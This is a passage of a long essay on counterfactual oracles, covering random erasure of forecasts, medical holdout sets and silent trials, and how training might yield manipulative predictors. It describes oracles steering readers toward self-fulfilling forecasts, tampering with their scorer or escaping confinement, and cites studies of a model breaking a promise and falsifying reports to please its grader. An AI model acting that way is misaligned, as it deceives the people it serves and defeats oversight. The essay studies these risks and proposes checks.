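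The service can't exempt her question, because an oracle that recognised the exemption would have no reason to be accurate. The service could reduce the rate for her question from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent and multiply the score by 50 when the draw hides the answer. Her expected loss would be much smaller, and the oracle's incentive would be just as strong. But nearly all the labels would come from less important questions, and accuracy on those might not carry over to hers.

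### Patients who receive no score

Doctors face a similar problem when they update risk scores. A patient with a high score gets treatment, the treatment works, and the records then make similar patients look safe. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

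*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the first problem with a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In its deliberately exaggerated example, a group of women has a 60 per cent risk under ordinary care and 2 per cent if nearly all of them take aspirin. Statisticians who refit the score to the treated women will put the group's risk at 2 per cent. Doctors may then give these women less attention than they would have without any score, and the risk could rise to 70 per cent.

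Their remedy is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary good practice, and the next version of the score learns only from them. If h patients out of N go without a score, the total cost is

k₁h + k₂(h)(N − h)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(h) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a holdout set of size h. The model of the advice service has the same form, with v + c in place of k₁ and k/h in place of k₂(h). Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also find the same square root: if the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/h, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population.

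The researchers worked out an example for a population of five million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year. Statisticians refit the score every five years, so N is about 400,000, and doctors give aspirin to the 10 per cent of women with the highest assessed risk. The best holdout size was 10,271, or about 2.6 per cent of the pregnancies, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the score improves with data, gave 13,313. The researchers estimated the rate of improvement from synthetic data because they did not have the original patient data.

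The two answers differ by about 3,000 women, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years hardly changes, at 8,172 for the first and 8,164 for the second. Small errors in the size of a holdout set therefore do little harm. To guard against large ones, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the high side, because losses rise at most linearly above the best size and can rise faster below it. The advice service should do the same. Four points above its best rate, at 9 per cent, its net value is still 539, but four points below, it is −30.

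Holding patients out also has to continue for as long as the score is in use. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when risks keep drifting, the loss from never updating the score, or from refitting it to treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population. With holdout sets and sufficiently frequent updates, the loss can grow more slowly, in proportion to the population to the power of two-thirds. People's considered judgements presumably drift as well, so a council would have to keep erasing after it had collected its 50 labels.

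### Who should go without

Holdout sets are not yet standard practice, partly because they deny some patients a useful tool. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) compare two real scores. SPARRA estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors can consult it, but they consider it alongside much other information, and any harm from going without it is likely to be small and gradual. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be defensible for SPARRA, but they consider one for the sepsis model a gross violation of research ethics, even with the patients' consent.

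Most forecasts of reflective endorsement are closer to SPARRA. The woman can still think about the job without a forecast, and the council can still consult its residents. But Chislett and colleagues also point out that withholding a score tends to do the most harm where an inaccurate score would also do the most harm. The same is likely true of an oracle's forecasts, so the questions where people most want to avoid erasures may also need the most labels.

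They also compare ways of choosing which patients go without the score. A simple random sample gives the best data. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random gives everyone in one place the same care, but those places may not represent the rest, just as one group of related questions may not. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other people, so a score trained on their data may be less accurate for everyone else.

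An advice service can avoid part of this last problem by requiring every client to agree, before asking, to reflect for a month if the draw hides the answer. People who accept that condition are probably unusual, but the draw divides them at random, so clients who read their forecasts resemble those who do not. The labels would be a poor guide only to people who refused the condition, and the service gives those people no forecasts.

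### Where reflection is harder than medicine

A hospital already records whether each patient develops pre-eclampsia, so the harm of going without a score is almost the only loss in getting a label. If reflection were free in the advice service's model, the best erasure rate would be 10 per cent and the net value would be 810. But somebody has to organise and pay for each reflection, and at a high enough price the scheme stops being worthwhile. The pre-eclampsia example also has 400,000 separate pregnancies to draw on, whereas a council has a few dozen questions a year, many of them related, and puts them to the same residents.

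Doctors may also learn how a score behaves and apply what they have learned to patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because a lasting change in doctors' habits becomes part of ordinary care. The problem is harder to dismiss for reflection, because residents who have read a hundred forecasts of their own opinions may have a fair idea of what the oracle would predict about the next proposal. The unread baseline would then describe people who had not seen this forecast but could guess it.

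Hiding also has a different purpose in a holdout set, where it protects the data from the effects of treatment. The score has no incentives that the choice of patients could affect, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues can take their holdout patients from the last part of each period, just before the next update, to keep the data as fresh as possible. An oracle that knew of such a schedule would have no incentive to be accurate for the rest of the period.

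### Predictions that nobody sees

A holdout patient has no score, so there is no hidden prediction to check. Hospitals do check hidden predictions in silent trials, in which researchers withhold a system's predictions about real patients from the doctors. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a system that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. The system had learned from the images of 294 patients. In the original test, it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

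From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the system's predictions while the doctors treated patients as usual. On 523 observations from 150 patients, its ranking scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The researchers first suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both raised the score only to 51 per cent. The main cause was that the image files were in a different format from the originals. After the team converted them, the score rose to 85 per cent. After retraining on both sets of patients, the system reached 91 per cent in a second silent trial with 202 patients.

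Fifty labels would probably have exposed a failure that large, though they could not reveal a six-point bias. This is a good reason to erase some answers even when the oracle no longer needs training. An oracle that had done well in tests might fail on a council's real questions because of something as simple as a file format, and people influenced by its forecasts might make it look accurate anyway.

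Silent trials take little extra work when the outcome will become known anyway. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial of 1,052 admissions at a London children's hospital in the first half of 2024. The system predicted each child's length of stay on admission, and the hospital learned the actual length when the child went home. However, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a global review of silent trials found that methods varied hugely, no formal guidelines existed, and some trials used accuracy measures that had no clinical use.

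A silent trial hides every prediction for a while, then shows them all. This works for a kidney model, which gains nothing by behaving differently once doctors can see its predictions. An oracle that seeks reward, however, would stop being scored just as people began to rely on its answers. Christiano's random choice avoids this because, as he argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, it leaves no noticeable difference between the cases the system learns from and the rest.

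The council could combine the two by hiding its first 50 weekly forecasts and then continuing with random erasures at a low rate. Even with two-year reflections, it would have 50 labels after about three years instead of 21 years, and it could check the oracle before relying on it. Nobody would have read the 50 forecasts, so none of them could influence the other panels. But the council would have to pay for 50 panels, most running at the same time, and would get nothing from the oracle until the last panel had voted.

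## Train a predictor that answers as the score assumes

A council can use fifty hidden forecasts to measure how accurate its oracle has been, but not to learn how the oracle arrives at its answers. The proof about the unread baseline applies to a system that chooses whichever answer has the highest expected score, and developers can't program that rule into a network directly. They adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. The resulting system might estimate the panel's vote, or it might try to get a low penalty recorded by any means it can find. Both kinds of system would give the same forecasts on ordinary questions.

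### From a reward formula to a training run

Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine learning terms. Training is supervised, so an automatic scorer compares each forecast with a label and an update reduces the gap between them. The people who produce the label may read the question, but the forecast must not influence them. Updates continue while the oracle is in use, so it can adjust when the questions or the people change. The random draw that erases an answer also selects that episode for training.

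Wei Dai considers supervised training safer than reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out answers and repeats those that earned more reward. The arithmetic partly supports this. With a penalty of (F − o)², a supervised update treats the result F as fixed and moves the forecast o towards it, ignoring any effect that o has on F through a leak. Reinforcement learning compares the penalties that different forecasts received, so it also rewards a forecast for lowering the penalty by changing F.

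Suppose a fault let the woman in the job offer example read every answer before her verdict. Supervised updates that started from 0.45 would drift down to 0.15, and updates that started from 0.75 would stay there. A reinforcement learner that explored enough would end at 0.15 from either start, because the expected penalty is 0.1275 at 0.15 and 0.1875 at 0.75. Supervised training can therefore settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, but it does not search for the most predictable one.

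This advantage is harder to keep with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A label gives the correct vote share, but nobody has a record of the correct reasoning. Developers therefore usually fall back on reinforcement learning and reward whatever reasoning led to a good final answer.

Developers must also decide how to handle episodes in which people read the answer. Armstrong's formula gives these a reward of zero, and a critic of the design worried that so many uninformative zeros would confuse the learner. Zero is the best possible reward under a quadratic penalty, so a learner that compares each episode's reward with its running average would treat nearly every read answer as a success. These false successes favour no particular answer and cancel out over many episodes, but at an erasure rate of 5 per cent there are nineteen for each real score. Skipping the update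 after a read episode removes this noise without changing the incentive.

The same critic pointed out that a reinforcement learner begins by trying answers more or less at random, and that people would read most of them. One answer might happen to persuade its readers to release the oracle. Another participant thought the chance of that infinitesimal, and it is zero if the answer is only a percentage. Wei Dai raises a more ordinary concern, that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, possibly harmfully, whenever it is still adjusting to a new kind of question.

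### What the unpredictable draw guarantees

Developers normally train a system on labelled data collected before deployment. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes two ways this can fail. The data may go out of date, or it may contain accidental patterns that do not hold in real use. An oracle trained on last year's panels might learn that proposals with long briefings win, when the only reason was that one popular department wrote long briefings.

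Selecting training questions at random after the oracle answers addresses both problems, because any question might be selected and the oracle cannot predict which. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that good behaviour in training carries over to use. He also thought it was more than most applications need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to select training cases with a cryptographically secure random number generator. He valued it as a check that a robust solution exists for extreme cases.

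The guarantee concerns averages, so it does not rule out rare bad answers. Suppose an oracle gives a manipulative answer to one question in 1,000. At an erasure rate of 5 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that people will read that answer and the scorer will ignore it. Even if all 50 labels show no problem, the owners can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 6 per cent of answers are bad.

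It also covers only the answers, not their effects on readers. It stops holding if the owners stop the random draws, because an oracle that learned of the change could treat its readers differently. Christiano wrote that the idea had largely settled only the narrow versions of his concern about using people to define correct behaviour, and that many related issues remained open.

### The real penalty and the recorded one

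Turner had objected that the oracle might tamper with its scorer, and Wei Dai revised his first, reassuring answer as the discussion went on.

One commenter in the thread replied that gradient descent, the standard method of training by small adjustments, would not push a system towards tampering. An oracle that set its own penalty to zero would stop receiving corrections, but so would one that disrupted its training in some other way or copied itself to another machine. The commenter therefore treated tampering as a problem of inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to instil.

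Wei Dai then compared two possible oracles. One tries to reduce the real gap between its forecast and the label, while the other tries to reduce the number the scorer records and would falsify the record if it could. They give identical answers in every episode without tampering, so developers cannot tell them apart by their scores and would need another method, such as examining the system's internal workings.

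At first he thought that reliably producing the oracle that reduces the real gap would fully answer Turner's objection. He then noticed that this oracle could also reduce the gap by changing the label, if it escaped its confinement. In the council's case, it might interfere with the ballots. The design needs an oracle that reduces the real gap while reasoning as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does have some. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and asked whether training could feasibly produce one.

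A network trained with supervised updates won't necessarily reason as if the label were fixed, even though the arithmetic above shows that each update treats it as fixed.

Another commenter suggested that an oracle that seeks only a low penalty in its current episode might get people to run many copies of it in conditions where the right answer is easy to find, so that it would probably be one of those copies. Training would penalise this if it happened in a scored episode, and the commenter came to regard it as another inner alignment problem.

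### Goals that reach past the episode

The proof also assumes that the oracle seeks reward only in the current episode. Suppose it instead tried to reduce its total penalty over all future questions. Answering 0.15 instead of 0.45 adds 0.09 to the expected penalty if the draw hides the answer. If the woman reads 0.15, she loses confidence. Suppose this also makes her next verdict easier to predict, reducing the expected penalty on that question from 0.2475 to 0.1275.

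At an erasure rate of 5 per cent, the manipulation lowers the predictor's expected score by 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045 now and raises it by 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.0057 on the next question. The expected total therefore rises even if she asks only one more question. A lower erasure rate does not help, because it shrinks the loss by at least as large a proportion as the gain.

The longest dispute in the comments on Wei Dai's post was over whether training would produce an oracle with such a goal. Hubinger distinguished two ways it could. Some training methods explicitly reward good performance across episodes, in which case the designers have chosen the wrong objective. Ordinary methods do not, but they might still produce a system with longer-term goals if such systems are simpler or easier for training to find. Reinforcement learners commonly learn to value later rewards within an episode, and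 Hubinger thought it natural for them to keep doing so past the episode's end, since that boundary exists only in the training procedure.

Wei Dai doubted that this would happen to an oracle trained by supervised learning, whose episodes need not contain any later steps. Each time the oracle gave a hidden answer of 0.15, training would correct it towards 0.45. If part of the network controlled how far ahead the oracle planned, these corrections would gradually reduce that distance to zero. Even so, he thought researchers should probably try to solve inner alignment in general, because it could fail in too many ways for them to block each one separately.

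A third participant proposed a training rule that leaves a network unchanged after a success and randomises it completely after a failure. The rule depends only on the result of the current episode. But over many episodes, only networks that keep succeeding survive, including any that help cause their own success. The participant later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, though it might apply to evolutionary methods.

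Christiano replied that the rule in effect optimises total performance across episode boundaries. He suggested asking whether a system with a given property is more likely to come out of the training procedure. Under the randomising rule, a system that secures future rewards clearly is. He saw no obvious mechanism for this in normal reinforcement learning, and said that most algorithms in use roughly converge on optimising the reward in each episode. Whether a manipulative system would gain is a separate question. In the example above it would gain 0.0012 on balance, but supervised updates from hidden answers never compare the two totals, so they don't select for the gain.

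Soon afterwards, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested the distinction on very small systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In one test, a predictor makes two forecasts each round, and the best forecast for both quantities is zero. Forecasting more than 0.5 for one quantity adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error but removes all randomness from the other quantity in the next round. Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, often produced predictors that did, especially with large populations.

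We can learn little about current models from systems this small, but an advice service could repeat the mistake when it chooses between versions of its oracle. If each version serves its own clients and the service keeps the one with the lowest average penalty, it will favour the version that has made its clients most predictable. Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited its rivals. This nearly removed the effect in their simple tests but worked poorly in a simulated news site. The service could instead have every version forecast the same hidden episodes, so that all of them would benefit equally from any influence on the clients.

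General-purpose models may have longer-term concerns from earlier training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in test environments that mentioned neither training nor future models, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. In the paper's examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared, but the same reasoning could help a model protect goals that its developers would reject.

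An unpredictable draw gives some protection against a model that tries to avoid correction. Only hidden answers lead to updates, and the model cannot tell which answers will be hidden, so it would have to be accurate almost everywhere. It could still give a manipulative answer to a rare question on which influence is worth the risk of a correction. At an erasure rate of 0.1 per cent, that answer would reach its readers 999 times in 1,000.

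### Predicting somebody slightly different

An oracle with no incentive to influence anyone can still make predictions that fit someone other than the person it is meant to predict. Wei Dai asks whether an oracle that can't predict human behaviour exactly might predict a human-like agent whose values aren't human. A much milder error can still matter to someone who wants to know what she would endorse.

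Suppose that, among clients who look alike on the service's form, 60 per cent have a parent who depends on them. The form does not ask about parents. These clients have a 0.2 chance of approving of a move, and the others have a 0.9 chance. The oracle's best answer is 0.48 for everybody, although no client has that chance. Checking 50 labels would not reveal the problem, because about 48 per cent of clients would approve. The expected penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.13 for an oracle that could tell the two groups apart, but the owners have no such oracle.

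An oracle that knows too little about the woman can at least give an average when it predicts a percentage. A statement of her reasons has to be specific, though, and the oracle may write fluent reasoning that weighs money against family in a way she never would. The simulated voters became more hostile after a briefing while the real ones softened, which suggests that a model's idea of how people deliberate can be far from how they actually do.

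Choosing the option with the highest forecast favours overestimates. Suppose that 100 traffic schemes would each win 50 per cent of the panel's vote, and that the oracle's forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest forecast will be about 75 per cent, and a council that adopts that scheme will have picked the oracle's largest overestimate. A proper scoring rule rewards the oracle for keeping uncertain forecasts nearer the average, but with few labels it may not have learned how much nearer they should be.

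### Approval ratings and old forecasts

Anyone building an oracle today would probably start from a language model, and developers commonly tune those on human ratings of their answers. Such tuning rewards the model for answers that people have read. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that it explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators.

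Even a small reward of this kind can dominate the score. Suppose clients who want the job prefer encouraging forecasts, and their ratings add a bonus of 0.02 × o whenever they read an answer. At an erasure rate of 5 per cent, the oracle does best by maximising

−0.05 · (o − 0.45)² + 0.95 · 0.02 · o

The best answer is 0.64, 19 points above the honest one. The bonus is at most 0.02, but it applies in 19 out of 20 episodes. Stopping the ratings before the oracle's own training begins would remove the bonus, though 50 hidden labels may not be enough to undo habits the model has already learned.

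Forecasts that people have read can also influence later forecasts through the training text, even without any reward. Suppose the service retrains its oracle every year on all its clients' verdicts and doesn't record who read each forecast. It starts with an honest forecast of 0.45. The 95 per cent of clients who read this approve 40 per cent of the time, and the rest approve 45 per cent of the time, so the next version learns to answer 0.40. If clients respond to forecasts between 0.15 and 0.45 in the same linear way as before, the answer falls to 0.29 after the fifth retraining and eventually settles at 0.22. Each retrained version's answer matches the overall approval rate among the previous year's clients. Newspapers and forums that report forecasts together with their outcomes could have the same effect on a model trained on public text.

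The simple remedy, as with medical risk scores, is to train only on the clients who did not read a forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest a more general remedy as part of a rival design that learns from a fixed dataset. Their system would store most published text as a record that a certain source made a certain claim on a certain date, and would reserve plain statements of fact mainly for direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs. A published forecast would then be evidence about what a forecaster said, and its readers' later verdicts would be evidence about people who had seen it. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into such records must achieve but do not supply a finished method.

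### Models that work out what the grader wants

Some models have learned to track the process that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using versions saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that did not include safety training. This is hard to measure because a model pursuing its grader's approval behaves the same as one pursuing its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

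To separate the two, the researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a certain tool, which the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use.

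| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. In 14 coding tests using harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the model followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, while its choices between users, developers and the law changed comparatively little.

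The implications for a counterfactual oracle are mixed, because the proof describes a system that pursues its score. A grader-pleasing model should forecast honestly if it believes that an automatic scorer compares hidden forecasts with labels, but it should tell clients what they like to hear if it believes that their satisfaction determines its reward, as it may have done in earlier training. A model with no interest in graders could also depart from the unread baseline, for instance by making a forecast more encouraging to be helpful. The builder needs the model either to believe the right things about its score or to be honest for some other reason.

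The evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results from the method, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce a measurable tendency to please the grader.

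Other researchers are trying to explain when it does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. A habit that helps only with spreadsheets gets reinforced only on spreadsheet tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help with every task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model, where reward-seeking can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it was very unlikely at the start. On this account, a small predictor trained only on panel votes would face less of this pressure than a general assistant doing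 the same work, though it would also have learned less about people.

### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is to ask the model the same question twice, telling it once that the client will read its answer and once that only the scorer will. The two forecasts should match. If forecasts become erratic when the model is told that the client will read them, this suggests that it no longer optimizes for accuracy when its answer won't be scored. If they instead move towards what clients hope to hear, this suggests that it has learned to please them.

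Matching forecasts are weaker evidence, because a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model sided with users against a grader's stated preference because it reasoned that graders would really reward this. A builder could avoid this problem by adapting their method. One copy of the oracle would learn from synthetic documents that its grader rewards encouraging forecasts while clients want accurate ones, and another copy would learn the opposite. If the first copy's forecasts for the same clients are consistently higher, the oracle is following its grader. Each copy in the original experiments trained on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of these documents, so the method is affordable for a developer but probably not for a city council.

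Simulated clients allow a more direct test. The builder can program them so that the unread baseline is 0.45 and forecasts of 0.15 and 0.75 fulfill themselves when read, then train the oracle on thousands of episodes at almost no cost. Its answers should settle near 0.45. The builder can then deliberately add a leak and see whether the answers move to 0.15 or 0.75. If they don't, the test was too insensitive for the earlier result to be reassuring.

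Once the oracle is in use, its owners can compare the forecasts hidden by the draw with those that clients read. The draw comes after the answer, so the two groups' averages should differ only by chance. With 50 hidden forecasts, 950 read ones and a standard deviation of 0.2 among forecasts, the difference has a standard error of about 0.03. A gap of more than about 0.06 would suggest that the oracle can predict the draw, or that someone is interfering with it. A program must make this comparison, since nobody may read the hidden forecasts before the labels are in.

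It is worth searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of graders, though finding none proves little. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of o3's transcripts on tests designed to look for it. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. These checks would have raised much less concern about the early version of o3 than about the late one. Because a counterfactual oracle keeps learning while in use, its owners need to repeat all of the checks after substantial updates.

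## Use a forecast about a world in which nobody read it

Even if an oracle passes all these checks, the woman with the job offer can misread its answer. A forecast of 0.45 means that about 45 in 100 people in circumstances like hers would approve of the move after reflecting for a month without seeing the forecast. But she has seen it, and in the earlier worked example, reading it lowers her chance of approving to 0.40.

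An unread month still differs slightly from a month without an oracle, because she knows that she asked, that the oracle answered, and that the draw hid the answer. Naito and Shirado found that people gave up a guaranteed dollar more often just because they believed an AI had predicted their choice. The unread baseline may therefore include some influence from the existence of a forecast, though not from the hidden number.

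### Heitzig's objection

Heitzig argues that a question about an unread answer contains a false premise. It asks how likely something is "assuming I never learn this answer", but anyone who reads the answer has learned it. Heitzig adds that the reader was never in that situation, because she knew when she asked that she would read the answer. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. *Contest* had already conceded in 2019 that a counterfactual oracle's answer might mean nothing real to its readers, since "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit".

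The claim that she was never in that situation is too strong when the erasures are real. At an erasure rate of 5 per cent, she could get a blank reply when she asks, and some of the service's other clients do get one. The forecast describes those clients. Similarly, a patient who takes a new drug can learn something from how the placebo group fared, but she would be wrong to read it as her own prognosis.

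A forecast about the world in which someone reads it also has a drawback. In the worked example, only the self-fulfilling answers of 0.15 and 0.75 stay accurate once she reads them, and she can't learn from either one where her own thinking would have led.

Asking what would happen if a given forecast were read avoids the false premise that nobody reads it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking a predictor how probable an event would be if its answer were q, for several values of q. For the woman, the replies would be 0.15 if she read 0.15, 0.40 if she read 0.45 and 0.75 if she read 0.75. Bengio and colleagues similarly have their predictor treat a released answer as something set from outside, so that it can estimate what would follow from each possible release. But Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting such estimates right is an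 open problem, and Heitzig points out that only the answer actually given is ever compared with an outcome. If the woman read the whole list of replies, she would also be in a situation that none of them describes.

Heitzig doesn't want to remove the influence of forecasts, because people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore influenced, by its answers. On this view, the danger is letting the oracle choose among several self-fulfilling answers. The main objection to unread forecasts is then that they may not answer the reader's question, depending on what she wants to know.

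### When nobody will do the reflecting

Suppose the city council considers 40 small traffic schemes a year and can afford panels for only two. A 5 per cent erasure rate yields about two panels. For the other 38 schemes, officials read a forecast of how a panel would vote and act on it.

No panel will meet on those 38 schemes, so there is no real vote for the forecast to influence or get wrong. The officials want to know how residents would have voted after spending six weeks on the question without seeing a forecast, and the oracle predicts that. Its premise that nobody reads the forecast is false, since the officials read it, but this does no harm because the imagined panel never sees it. The hidden labels also measure the error that matters to the council, the gap between the forecast and a real panel's vote.

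*Contest* relies on the same reasoning in its research-funding example, which it describes as "deferring to the judgement of our future or counterfactual selves". Christiano's machines also use predicted judgements this way.

However, the forecast replaces only the panel's verdict. Residents who sit on a panel also learn about the scheme, and their neighbours may accept a decision more readily because residents took part. If the council publishes the forecast, people who later judge the scheme for themselves may reach a different view than they would have if the forecast had gone unread.

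### When the reader has still to decide

The woman intends to reflect for a month whatever the oracle predicts. She wants to know what she will conclude, but reading a forecast on the first day can change her conclusion.

She could avoid most of this by reading the forecast later. The service would seal it until she had written down a verdict on the thirtieth day. A machine would compare the two and finalize the score before she opened the forecast. She could then treat the forecast as a second opinion and recheck her reasoning if it differed greatly from her verdict.

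This arrangement produces a label from every client and still gives everyone a forecast, so it is better than random erasure for people who will complete the reflection anyway. But the forecast saves them no time. The arrangement doesn't help the council, which wants forecasts because it can't afford the panels, or a client who would skip the month of reflection if she could.

### When somebody needs to know what the reader will do

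A recruiter deciding whether to keep the job open for the woman wants to know whether she will approve of the move. She has read her forecast, so the relevant chance is 0.40, and a recruiter who uses 0.45 is wrong by five percentage points. The error could be much larger for other people, since the score does not limit it. Heitzig's objection fully applies to this use.

If the service has measured how reading affects its clients, it can give the recruiter a corrected figure, which is accurate only as long as the woman doesn't see it. If she reads 0.40 instead of 0.45, her chance drops to about 0.36, and repeated corrections would eventually lower both the forecast and her chance to 0.15. A service that keeps correcting its published forecasts this way will end up with a self-fulfilling one, without intending to influence anybody.

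### What happens when people see predictions of their own choices

In the five-round version of Naito and Shirado's two-box puzzle, 201 participants saw each prediction only after they had chosen. The supposed AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the rule behind its predictions never changed.

Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6 per cent throughout, so growing trust in the AI does not explain the rise. Much of the rise may come from people learning that the uncertain box was empty, but that learning was incomplete. In the final round, 30.6 per cent of those whom the AI always expected to take both boxes still left the dollar behind, twice the 15.3 per cent in an earlier study in which a random generator filled the box.

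The task has little in common with a considered moral judgement. Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more, a session takes about fifteen minutes, and participants don't weigh reasons or hear objections. The task also can't show what happens when people read a prediction before they decide. But it does show that a forecaster's record can improve because people adapt to the forecaster, so an advice service can't treat rising accuracy among its readers as evidence that its oracle understands them.

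*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation much closer to the woman's. Its participants were 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who each faced a real decision between two options, most often about education, work or moving. Most of them talked for at least seven minutes to an AI simulation of themselves thirty years older, with an aged portrait and a copy of their voice. The simulation described how one of the options had turned out. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

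| Simulated future selves | Change measured | With simulation | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who chose option A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| One who chose option B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One for each option | Moved either way | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| One for each, plus a third option invented by the system | Chose the third option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

Each group had only 37 to 40 people, and the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the third row, 13 people changed their preference, compared with 4 in the control group. Similar numbers moved in each direction, so the overall popularity of the options would have hidden most of the change. Participants who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through, and the study didn't check what they eventually did.

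Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed these simulations to show how each option could turn out well, not to forecast anybody's verdict. They encouraged participants to treat the simulations as aids to imagination rather than prophecies, but participants' preferences still shifted.

The closest evidence on moral questions is about other people's verdicts. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 disputes from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of 2,159 participants judged two disputes and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of forum users had agreed with them, but no arguments, and everyone judged the disputes again.

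Seeing only this split raised the share of weakened judgements, in which people changed their verdict or became less confident, from 5.3 to 15.9 per cent. People in the minority weakened their judgements 27.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.9 per cent for those in the majority. Among people who had not started at full confidence, the split also raised the share who became more confident without changing their verdict, from 8.6 per cent in the control group to 25.9 per cent.

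A split of this kind resembles the council's forecast of 60 per cent support, and it had an effect within minutes. But the split showed what strangers had already concluded, whereas a forecast is about what the reader, or people like her, will conclude. The study also didn't test whether the changes lasted.

An AI's reasons may influence people more than its verdict does. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's answers to moral dilemmas had little influence when participants saw only the answers. When the AI also gave its reasoning, participants went along with it about as often as others went along with a human majority. They were also more satisfied with their own answers. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a council should ask for a panel's predicted arguments as well as its vote. Readers can check arguments, but may also be swayed by them more than by a percentage.

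People can also be wrong about their own beliefs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had people fill in a paper survey of moral opinions and then used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just written. A woman who reads that she will approve of a move may find reasons to support it just as easily. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about people's survey answers made them see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily.

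Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the same kind of trick in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, whereas earlier work in Sweden had found one. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. These three studies gave people a false record of the past, and an honest forecast may affect them differently.

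None of these experiments showed people a forecast of their own considered verdict and then gave them weeks to reach it. The results make some effect likely, but they don't show how large it would be or even which direction it would take.

### Is a verdict worse for having a forecast behind it?

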